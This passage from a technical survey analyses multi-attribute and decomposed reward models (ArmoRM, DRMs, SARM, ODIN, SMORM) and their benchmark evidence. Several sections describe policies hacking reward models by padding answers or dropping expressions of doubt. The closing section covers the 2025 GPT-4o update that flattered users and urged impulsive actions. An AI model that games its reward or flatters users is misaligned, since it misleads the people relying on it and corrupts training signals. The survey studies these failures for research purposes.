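A gate suits specialised fields, where different questions call for different kinds of evidence. *Mecellem Models* (Uğur, Göksu et al., 2026) adapts ArmoRM's design to Turkish law. Its reward model, Muhakim, scores references to statutes, legal accuracy, references to case law, linguistic coherence, and depth. The gate should give more weight to statute references when the question is about a regulation, and to case law references when it is about precedent. As in ArmoRM, the gate reads only the prompt, and a separate step reduces the bias towards long answers.

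Uğur and colleagues used Muhakim to compare language models before and after extra training on Turkish legal texts. They gave each model 116 legal questions, along with the first 5 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of a reference answer. The extra training usually raised the scores, often by more than 100%, especially when the models saw only a few tokens. These percentages mean little, because some of the original scores were close to zero or negative. The comparison also relies on Muhakim's judgements being right, so it isn't evidence that the gate weights the five attributes as a lawyer would.

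### Standings on RewardBench 2

ArmoRM's 2024 result is a poor guide to how it compares with newer models. Some training sets overlapped with RewardBench. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 overlapping pairs from the training data of one of their models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely related for outside developers' models than for models they had trained themselves. They suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark. NVIDIA did so when it chose the attribute weights for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

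Neither ArmoRM nor Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues listed for RewardBench 2 in 2025. The lowest score on that list was 72.5, so the two models presumably either scored lower or weren't tested.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model about the same size as ArmoRM, scored highest, with 84.1. Its developers concentrated on collecting more and better preference pairs. It scored 98.4 on staying on topic and 96.7 on safety, but only 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Language models acting as judges came second and third, with 82.1 and 80.5. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which also doesn't predict separate attributes, scored 76.5, and the best Bradley-Terry model that Malik and colleagues trained scored 76.1.

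These results show that a reward model can lead the benchmark without attributes, but the models also differ in their backbones and data, so the results don't show that attributes reduce accuracy. The two approaches can also be combined. Uğur and colleagues built Muhakim on the backbone of that leading Skywork model, just as Wang and colleagues had built ArmoRM on a Bradley-Terry model two years earlier.

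## Decomposed Reward Models: finding dimensions without attribute labels

ArmoRM's 19 heads needed about 585,000 rated examples, and the heads cover only attributes that someone thought of in advance. A person choosing between two answers may care most about humour, which none of the heads measures. Preference pairs are cheaper to collect and reflect whatever the annotator cared about, but they don't record what that was.

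In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the dimensions from preference pairs alone. Their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) have hundreds or thousands of heads.

### From preference pairs to heads

The method has three steps:

1. Run a frozen backbone on both responses in every pair, and subtract the rejected response's feature vector from the preferred one's.
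2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these differences. PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
3. Use each direction as the weights of a linear head. A backbone with 4,096 features yields 4,096 heads.

Imagine a backbone with only two features, detail and friendliness, and four preference pairs from annotators with different tastes:

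| Pair | Preferred response | Difference in detail | Difference in friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More detailed, friendlier | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Less detailed, less friendly | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | More detailed, less friendly | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | Less detailed, friendlier | −1 | 1 |

A single Bradley-Terry head learns nothing from this data, because every pair has an opposite that cancels it out. The best weights are (0, 0). PCA instead looks at how much the differences vary. The average squared difference is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for each feature, and the average product of the two differences is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. These numbers form the covariance matrix, and PCA computes its eigenvectors:

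- Head 1 is (0.71, 0.71), with a variance of 4. It scores detail plus friendliness.
- Head 2 is (0.71, −0.71), with a variance of 1. It scores detail minus friendliness.

The sign of each head is arbitrary. PCA could just as easily return (−0.71, −0.71), which favours curt, unfriendly answers, so Luo and colleagues note that both signs need to be considered.

PCA also barely uses the preference labels. If the annotator had chosen the other response in pair 3, the differences would be −1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1, but their squares and product would be the same. The labels affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts first. The heads therefore describe how two responses to a prompt tend to differ, and people may not care about those differences.

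Luo and colleagues argue mathematically that the two are related. They approximate the Bradley-Terry objective for small score differences, add a penalty on large weights, and conclude that the best head is roughly an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. But they leave unspecified a constant whose value is −1/4. With that value, the only solution is a head whose weights are all zero, as in the example above, so the support for PCA comes from the experiments and not from this argument.

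PCA forces the heads to be at right angles, regardless of people's preferences. Real attributes often overlap, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2. If two such attributes correspond to nearby directions in the backbone's features, PCA can't return both. In the example, it returned mixtures of detail and friendliness rather than either attribute on its own.

### What the heads tracked

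Luo and colleagues used 550,000 preference pairs, some labelled by people and others by GPT models. Their two main backbones were existing reward models, one built on Gemma 2B and one on Llama 3 8B. They selected the 100 heads with the largest variance and tested them on RewardBench and on five categories of RPR, a dataset of personalised preferences. The categories included humour and scientific rigour.

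The first head performed best overall. With the Gemma backbone, it scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a single head trained on all the pairs (73.3%), even though the method barely uses the labels. The first head probably did so well because the backbone was already a reward model, so its features varied most with the quality it had learned to score.

Some later heads did better than the trained head on particular categories. The tenth Gemma head reached 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the trained head, and the thirteenth reached 88.5% on linguistic creativity, compared with 81.7%. None of the 100 Gemma heads matched the trained head on safety.

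These figures are somewhat inflated because Luo and colleagues used the test results to pick the best of 100 heads for each category. With 80 questions, the best of 100 heads with random outputs would score about 65% if each head's sign could also be flipped. This selection effect can't explain the 96.4% score, but it makes smaller gains less impressive.

Each head takes its name from a test category it does well on. The tenth Gemma head is the "humour" head, but it also tied for the best score on user-friendliness, so it may track something both categories share, such as a casual tone. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the heads by hand to see what each one measures.

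### Adapting the heads to a new user

A few comparisons from a new user are enough to set weights for the heads. Each head gets a weight proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss is its average Bradley-Terry loss on the user's comparisons. Suppose a user of the two-feature model prefers a response that is 1 higher on detail and 1 lower on friendliness than the alternative. Head 1 scores the two responses equally, so its loss is 0.69. Head 2 scores the preferred response 1.41 higher, so its loss is 0.22. The weights are 0.38 and 0.62, and the combined head is (0.71, −0.17), which rewards detail and slightly penalises friendliness.

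Luo and colleagues compared this with three baselines: the single trained head, a set of heads trained together on the same pairs, and 100 random heads. All except the single head used the new user's examples, 5 for each RPR category and 15 for each RewardBench category. The table gives the better of two kinds of random heads:

| Backbone and test | Single head | Trained set of heads | Random heads | DRM |
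|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, RPR | 71.4% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, RPR | 84.4% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

DRMs had the best average every time, but random heads achieved 13.4 of the 18.6 points gained on RPR with Gemma. Random heads help because some of 100 arbitrary directions will match the user's preferences by chance, and reweighting uses the user's examples to give those directions more weight. The components found by PCA add a smaller but fairly consistent gain. The exception is Llama 3 on RewardBench, where the advantage over the single head is only 1.4 points. Luo and colleagues report scores of both 86.2% and 87.1% for that single head, so the gain is hard to distinguish from noise.

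The "users" in this test were also simulated. Each one was a test category, such as humour, so the five examples revealed which category was being tested. The single head did not have this information, and training it further on the same five examples would have been a fairer comparison. With only three examples, the DRM results were unstable, and on RewardBench the benefit of more examples levelled off after about 15.

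The method also worked with an ordinary chat model, Gemma 2 9B, as the backbone. DRMs scored 83.0% on RewardBench and 79.6% on RPR, compared with 75.9% and 74.6% for the single head. These are relative gains of 9.4% and 6.7%. The paper's text gives the gains as 7.8% and 26%, but those figures match the comparison with random heads.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder assumes that only a few dimensions matter for any one response, and it does not require the dimensions to be at right angles to each other. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, nearly all of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one fixed direction for each active latent. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector while keeping the number of active latents low.

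For example, suppose the decoder has directions for detail (1, 0), friendliness (0, 1) and both together (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the vector (2, 2) from the first two latents, each with a value of 2, or more sparsely from the third alone, with a value of 2.8. Researchers hope that each latent found this way corresponds to one recognisable idea.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, using ordinary web text, then removed the later layers and added a linear head. Each active latent in the autoencoder adds its value times its weight in the head to the reward. The head learns these weights from preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The 8B version has 65,536 latents, of which at most 192 are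 active for any response.

GPT-4o labeled SARM's latents from passages that activated them. It labeled one with a negative weight "harmful actions and advice", which fits its example passages about stealing credit cards and deleting evidence. It labeled another "ethical considerations", although one of that latent's three published examples is only an offer to answer further questions.

In the main test of these latents, Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the latent most associated with safe responses. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly moved. This shows that a developer can adjust the scores of one kind of response with little effect on the rest. It doesn't test whether GPT-4o's names for the latents are accurate, because the researchers chose the latent by how often it was active on preferred responses.

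SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while ArmoRM scored 66.5. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when the researchers replaced its trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. SARM's result was good for a model with 4.3 billion parameters, though well below the 84.1 of the leading Skywork model. Comparing SARM with a plain linear head on the same shortened backbone would show more directly whether the autoencoder reduces accuracy.

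*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses existing autoencoders and leaves the language model unchanged. It scores each latent by subtracting how often it is active on rejected responses from how often it is active on preferred ones, so a latent active on 60% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones scores 0.4. It keeps the 128 latents with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest, measures how far a response's feature vector points along each of their 256 directions, and trains a small network to turn these measurements into a score for the response. Unlike PCA, this method uses the preference labels to choose the directions.

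The names came from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. For the version trained on truthfulness data, 4 of the top 10 latents had names related to judging whether a statement is correct, such as "negation or disagreement". Liu and colleagues did not test whether the names were accurate. The final network also combines the directions non-linearly, so a developer can't see how much each one contributed, as they can with SARM.

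With Gemma 2 9B, SparseRM was 90.2% to 94.4% accurate on three tests of safety and truthfulness. Random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate, while a reward model that used the full feature vector was up to 0.3 points more accurate. When the researchers used each reward model to filter training pairs for a policy, SparseRM's policies scored 79.9% and 60.4% on the two safety tests, compared with 78.7% and 59.5% for the full vector. The selected directions may generalise better to new responses, but gains of about a point are weak evidence for this.

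### Checking the names

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) more thoroughly tested the names they gave to dimensions. To explain seven preference datasets, they trained a separate autoencoder for each one on the difference between the two responses' text embeddings. Each autoencoder had only 32 latents, with about four active per pair.

GPT-5 named each latent after seeing five pairs in which the latent was strongly active. A second model then read new pairs and used only the name to judge which response had more of the quality. The researchers kept a name only if these judgements correlated significantly with the latent's values on 300 pairs. A significant correlation can still be weak, so they treat the names as starting points for looking at the data.

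Some annotators had written down why they preferred a response. When a language model compared these explanations with the four active latents, at least one latent matched in 60.4% of cases, versus 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive latents. Three outside researchers also reviewed the 47 latents that predicted preferences and judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

Movva and colleagues used the preference labels only after finding the latents, to estimate how each latent affects a response's chance of winning when length is held fixed. This separates the differences a dataset contains from the differences people care about, which DRMs do not clearly separate. An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), compresses preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant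 preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

The researchers found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, strongly dislike refusals. Refusing lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and the other response was often harmful. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing yields 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal latent was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in the other categories.

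The named latents predicted preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model. In Movva and colleagues' tests, the latents averaged an AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The latents therefore captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. These results cover only subjective conversations. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. Without that information, the method can't find correctness as a dimension.

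Named latents also let a developer choose what to personalise. In one dataset, annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the weight of the latent for this preference for each person, and did not personalise political or moral preferences. With 16 conversations per person, AUC improved by up to 1.1%. This is far less than the gains DRMs showed for simulated users, but it came from adjusting a single latent for real annotators.

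### Starting with the names

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reverses the order, naming the dimensions before fitting directions to them. A language model first suggests reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses thousands of these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The model next judges which option in a pair has more of each quality, and the researchers convert its judgements into scores. Finally, they fit a direction in a text embedding to predict the scores for each dimension.

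In this method, the language model supplies the names and the judgements that define the directions. The researchers measured how much the dimensions overlap and how much of the variation between options they cover, but did not compare them with an independent list of what people care about. A bias in the language model could therefore affect the dimensions without showing up in these checks.

The researchers tested the dimensions with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each person. Using the 10 named dimensions instead of 10 random directions raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did better than PCA on dilemmas and about equally well on films, although they captured only about half as much of the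 variation. So the directions along which options vary most aren't necessarily the best for predicting what people want.

The evidence for language model responses is much weaker. The method produced 15 plausible dimensions, including conciseness, structure and depth, but they covered only 6% of the variation between responses, about a seventh of what PCA could cover. They also overlapped more than the dimensions for films, wines or dilemmas. The researchers did not test whether the dimensions predict people's choices between responses.

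### The identification problem

Consider a user who cares only about detail. With one head for detail and one for friendliness, the user's weights are 1 and 0. With the two PCA heads from the earlier example, the weights are 0.71 and 0.71:

0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0)

Both versions give every response the same score, but the first suggests that the user is indifferent to friendliness, and the second that the user values two qualities equally.

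The same is true for any number of linear heads. Let W be a matrix with one head per row, f a response's feature vector, and a the user's weights. For any invertible matrix M,

aᵀ(Wf) = (aᵀM⁻¹)(MWf)

The rows of MW are a new set of heads, and aᵀM⁻¹ contains the user's weights for them. Every response keeps its total score, whatever the user's weights were, so collecting more preferences, even from more users, can't show which set of heads is right. High accuracy is evidence that the heads together contain useful information, but it doesn't show that any single head matches something people care about.

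Fit alone cannot determine which dimensions to use, so each method relies on something else as well. PCA assumes that the directions are orthogonal and ranks them by variance, while *From Weights to Words* relies on a language model's explanations of people's choices. Autoencoders assume sparsity, but developers still have to choose the number of latents. Movva and colleagues chose 32, partly for readability, because they found that using more made the results more redundant and less interpretable with almost no gain in accuracy. One benefit of paying for attribute ratings is that they tie each head to a scale that people have defined.

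A separate problem arises when attributes occur together in the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wants small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and nothing in a Bradley-Terry model favours the sensible explanation. Movva and colleagues found a real case where mentioning sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they disliked these mentions for being irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model might instead learn to penalise sustainability everywhere. New pairs in which sustainability is relevant could separate these explanations, whereas no new pairs could separate W from MW.

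If a developer only wants to predict a user's choices, it doesn't matter much which of several equivalent sets of heads they use, but it does matter when people read the heads' names as explanations or set the weights themselves. Asking people whether an explanation seems right is only a partial check. In one version of the film experiment, participants could confirm or remove the model's inferences about their taste. They preferred the resulting summaries, but the corrections did not improve the model's predictions of their choices.

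## ODIN and SMORM: extra heads against reward hacking

Most attribute heads measure something a developer wants to reward. A head can also capture a feature the developer wants to ignore, usually response length, so that the developer can remove it from the reward before training the policy.

### Why length is an easy target

People comparing two answers often prefer the longer one, sometimes with good reason, since it can contain more information. A reward model trained on their choices learns that length predicts preference. The policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common form of reward hacking in practice.

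The data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The preferred response was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs. An ordinary scalar reward model picked the preferred response 86.8% of the time when it was longer, but only 39.3% of the time when it was shorter. The second figure is below chance, which can't be seen from the model's overall accuracy of 70.1%.

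ODIN first tried to reduce length hacking by adjusting reinforcement learning. A stronger KL penalty limited the growth in length, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and reduced its gains. Capping the reward helped at some settings and hindered learning at others. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token also helped. ODIN found no simple rule for choosing these settings together, so it changed the reward model instead.

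### ODIN's two heads

ODIN has two linear heads on one backbone, a quality head Q and a length head L. Both learn from ordinary preference pairs, with three loss terms:

ranking loss = −log σ([Q(chosen) + L(chosen)] − [Q(rejected) + L(rejected)])

length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores. The length loss pushes everything related to length into L. Its minimum is −1, when Q has no correlation with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. If Q's correlation in a batch is 0.3 and L's is 0.8, the loss is −0.5. The orthogonality loss pushes the two heads' weights, w_Q and w_L, towards a right angle, so that the heads draw on different directions in the backbone's features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both the length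 and orthogonality losses, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues normalise the weights to prevent this.

Suppose a padded answer scores 1 for quality and 2 for length, while a concise answer scores 1.5 for quality and 0.5 for length. The padded answer has the higher total, 3 against 2. But the developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning, so the policy trains only on the quality scores, which favour the concise answer.

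The model adds its linear heads in a fixed sum, so the second head doesn't let it represent any ranking that a single head couldn't. The model left after training is also an ordinary scalar reward model. The length head can make a difference only by changing what the backbone and the quality head learn.

### ODIN's results in 2024

The quality head scored responses almost independently of length, with one rank correlation between reward and length falling from 0.42 to 0.01. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the shorter response was better, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still below chance, so removing the correlation was not enough for the model to recognise good short answers reliably.

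The ODIN paper tested the effect on policies by training Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model, with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the original Vicuna's. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the paper plotted its scores against average answer length and compared the best score each method reached at each length. The original model's answers averaged 220 tokens. ODIN's policies scored higher than the others at every average length from 210 tokens upwards, even though the others had the benefit of length penalties, capped rewards and a larger search for good settings.

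Eight college students also compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN's policy in every comparison, and by a wider margin when the responses were longer. In one published example, a user asks for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy corrects the sum to 8 in 18 tokens. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty takes 69 tokens because it repeats the correction and then offers further help.

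These results are good evidence that the method helped this policy on this data. The models are old and small by current standards, and the reward model was trained on only 22,065 comparisons.

### Biases that remain when length is gone

A score can depend on length even when its correlation with length is zero. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens get quality scores of 0, 2 and 0. The correlation is zero, but a policy can still raise its score by writing 200 tokens whatever the question. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which uses ODIN for comparison, makes a similar objection and classes ODIN among methods that assume a linear relationship between length and reward.

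Later work suggests that length bias is hard to remove. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the most successful of several methods still left a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses. Some of that correlation may reflect real differences in quality. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one reward model had already been trained against length bias, and a further correction raised its rank correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44.

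A policy can also exploit features other than length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several, including the number of paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words copied from the prompt. ODIN has no head for any of these.

Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong scalar reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs per setting. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely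 reason is that expressions of doubt add tokens, so a policy penalized for length drops them.

This experiment used an explicit penalty, so it doesn't show that ODIN has the same side effect. However, Lamparth and colleagues analyze corrections that include ODIN's design and ArmoRM's subtraction of verbosity. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere. In the proof, the same reward model and correction give identical test scores but lead to different outcomes with four different starting policies. The remedy is to train a policy, or at least run best-of-n, and measure other features as well as length. None of the 30 published works they surveyed measured whether its policy had become overconfident.

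### SMORM's joint training

If length is too narrow a target, a reward model might do better with heads for several qualities at once. This is the approach of SMORM, the Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model, which Zhang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Harvard developed in 2025. It has one scalar head and a set of attribute heads on the same backbone, and trains them together:

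loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) + (a₁ − r₁)² + … + (aₖ − rₖ)²

Here s is the scalar head's score, a₁ to aₖ are the predicted attribute scores and r₁ to rₖ are the annotators' ratings. The first term uses preference pairs and the others use rated responses, which can come from a different dataset. ArmoRM trains its attribute heads on a frozen backbone, whereas both parts of SMORM's loss change the features that all the heads share.

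After training, there are three ways to score a response:

- SMORM-F uses the scalar head alone.
- SMORM-L takes the mean of the attribute scores.
- SMORM-M averages the scores from both kinds of head.

SMORM-L uses a plain mean of the attribute scores, so with HelpSteer2's five attributes it rewards complexity and verbosity. A response that scores 3, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 1 each for complexity and verbosity, averages 2.4. Padding it with technical language until the last two scores reach 3 raises the average to 3.2. NVIDIA's published weights at least penalize verbosity.

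### The reward hacking experiment

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on prompts unlike those the reward model learned from. They built every reward model on Gemma-2B, taking preference pairs from Skywork's collection of 80,000 and attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. They kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also appear in the Skywork data, so the attribute heads trained on new labels but no new text.

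The policy, also Gemma-2B, trained with PPO on 20,000 prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback, and the researchers held out 1,000 more for testing. For best-of-n, they raised n from 1 to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 0 to 5. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

Besides SMORM and a plain scalar model, they tested ODIN and GRM, a reward model that also keeps practising text generation during training. They also averaged the outputs of a scalar model and an attribute model trained separately. The table shows what happened to the gold score:

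| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Separate scalar and attribute models | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with the plain scalar model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Best results | Best results |

ODIN's failure under PPO supports the view that length is too narrow a target, but this test was harsher than the original one. Zhang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the policy near its starting point. The original ODIN experiments used a KL penalty and trained the policies on prompts from the reward model's training dataset.

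The separately trained attribute model helped under PPO but hurt in best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues blame its weak scoring, which lowers the quality of the average. The plain scalar model also beat ODIN and GRM in best-of-n.

SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M, even though the scalar head supplies its whole reward. Zhang and colleagues' original explanation, that a policy facing several attribute scores has to balance them, therefore doesn't apply to SMORM-F. As with ODIN's length head, the attribute heads can only have helped by affecting the features and the scalar head during training.

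The researchers repeated the experiment with reward models built on Mistral-7B. SMORM again performed best, but neither the plain scalar model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking. The small backbone may therefore explain much of the original failure. In a third version, the reward model's preference pairs and the policy's prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. The plain model's gold score rose and then fell under PPO, while SMORM's kept rising.

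As a check independent of the gold model, GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 500 prompts. SMORM-F's policy beat the plain model's by 75.7% to 23.8% and GRM's by 69.5% to 30.1%. The margins were slightly smaller with more preference data and with UltraFeedback's ratings in place of HelpSteer2's. However, GPT-4o was told to consider the "level of detail", and the comparison has no correction for length, so wordier answers may account for part of the gap.

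### What the theorem does not explain

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the scalar head is enough. It states that, for every response,

average attribute score ≥ c × scalar score − ε

where c and ε are constants. They conclude that a high scalar score guarantees respectable attribute scores, and that the scalar head can guide the attribute heads' choice between two responses.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a higher minimum for one response doesn't guarantee it a higher average. If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, response A with a scalar score of 4 must have an average attribute score of at least 1, and response B with a scalar score of 2 must have an average of at least 0. Averages of 1.2 for A and 3 for B both satisfy the theorem, but the attribute heads score B higher.

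The first conclusion depends on the size of ε, which could be very large. In the proof, ε is proportional to 1/√v, where v measures how much the differences between chosen and rejected features vary in the direction where they vary least. If v is 0.0001, this factor is 100. A guarantee that the average exceeds −50 is worthless on a rating scale from 0 to 4. Small values of v are likely in a backbone with thousands of features. Zhang and colleagues remark that the number of features exceeds the "intrinsic rank" of the data, which suggests that the features hardly vary in some directions.

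The theorem also assumes much of its conclusion, because it requires the attribute ratings, taken together, to have a non-negative correlation with the preference direction. This is reasonable for typical data, since people usually prefer responses with better ratings. But reward hacking happens when a policy finds unusual responses for which such a relationship no longer holds. If the total correlation is exactly zero, c is also zero and the scalar score provides no guarantee.

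A more basic difficulty is that the theorem would apply equally to heads fitted separately on a frozen backbone, so it isn't about joint training. The proof takes the features as given and works out the best scalar and attribute heads for them. The value of c depends on how the features relate to the ratings. That relationship exists even if nobody trains the attribute heads, although Zhang and colleagues argue that c would then drop to zero.

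Their second theorem comes closer to a real explanation. If preferences and ratings depend on the same backbone parameters, each rating adds information about those parameters and makes the estimates less noisy. In a simple case, the variance of an estimate is 1 divided by the amount of information. If preferences provide 100 units of information, the variance is 0.01, and adding 25 units from ratings reduces it to 0.008.

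This argument assumes that one set of parameters is right for both tasks and that training finds it without bias. If the tasks favor different backbone parameters, training on ratings can hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues found weak evidence of this when they varied the weight on the attribute loss. SMORM-F beat the plain scalar model at most settings, but did slightly worse when the attribute loss had ten times the weight of the preference loss.

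### Why attribute-only models fall short

Joint training also helped the attribute heads. Built on Mistral-7B and trained on 40,000 preference pairs and HelpSteer2, SMORM-L scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for attribute heads trained alone. This comparison favours SMORM, because the attribute-only model was not trained on the preference pairs.

A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B was fairer because Zhang and colleagues turned the attribute ratings into preference pairs, so both methods learned from the same annotations. Joint training raised the RewardBench score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2, and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. Random guessing would score about 50, so even the jointly trained models were poor.

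The researchers used RM-Bench's three levels of difficulty to find out where attribute models go wrong. In easy pairs the correct response is detailed and the wrong one is brief, in normal pairs both have the same style, and in hard pairs the correct response is the brief one. Of nine public models, NVIDIA's 340B model scored highest on hard pairs (56.1) but lowest on easy pairs (81.0). ArmoRM scored 50.1 on hard pairs and 82.5 on easy ones. A scalar model from Skywork did worse than both on hard pairs (46.6) and better on easy ones (89.0).

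Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to style. A penalty on verbosity helps when the correct response is brief, but can outweigh better content when the correct response is detailed. That fits NVIDIA's model, whose weights include such a penalty. It doesn't fit the attribute model that they trained themselves to study the problem. The table shows that model's average score for the correct response minus its score for the wrong one, in normalised units, on easy pairs:

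| Model and pairs | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute heads alone, all easy pairs | −0.11 | −0.32 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Attribute heads alone, pairs ranked wrongly | −0.76 | −0.87 | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Joint training, all easy pairs | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.26 | −0.30 |

In the pairs that the attribute model ranked wrongly, complexity and verbosity together favoured the correct response by 0.30, while helpfulness and correctness favoured the wrong one by 1.63. Even across all easy pairs, the correctness head scored the wrong response higher on average. The main problem was that the helpfulness and correctness heads measured those qualities poorly. Joint training made both differences positive, which suggests that the backbone learned something about content from the preference pairs that it had not learned from the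 ratings alone.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main evidence that attribute labels improve a scalar reward model comes from SMORM-F, which outperformed the plain model in the Gemma-2B experiment. The researchers had filtered out the extra responses, and SMORM-F doesn't use the attribute scores, so better features are the most plausible remaining explanation for its advantage.

The labels may not need to cover five attributes. Training the scalar head together with a single helpfulness head might have worked equally well. NVIDIA's 70B model did slightly better on RewardBench with helpfulness ratings alone than with all five, although that comparison didn't test resistance to reward hacking.

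Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the policies' answers changed during training. With the plain scalar model as the reward, only complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM-F, all five rose. This suggests less hacking, but the scores came from SMORM's own attribute heads, which share a backbone with the scalar head that trained the SMORM-F policy. An answer that exploits a flaw in the backbone could therefore score well on both. Human ratings, or an attribute model trained separately on other data, would be a fairer test. The rise in verbosity also shows that SMORM-F did not stop the policy from becoming wordier.

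The gold reward model may also share some of the proxies' biases. It gave low scores to the plain model's wordy policy, so it evidently doesn't reward verbosity alone, but it could still overrate answers that are both wordy and fluent. At 7 billion parameters, it is also no larger than the Mistral proxies it was meant to evaluate.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of SMORM's policy-training results. A useful replication would use a larger backbone, an ordinary KL penalty and human judges, and would track confidence and flattery as well as length.

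## Summed rewards: the GPT-4o update of 2025 and a controlled study of 2026

Adding a reward for something desirable can make a policy worse, even if the existing rewards stay in place. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it believes this contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported a case in which ChatGPT praised a remark as "deep as hell" and the user begged it to stop. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

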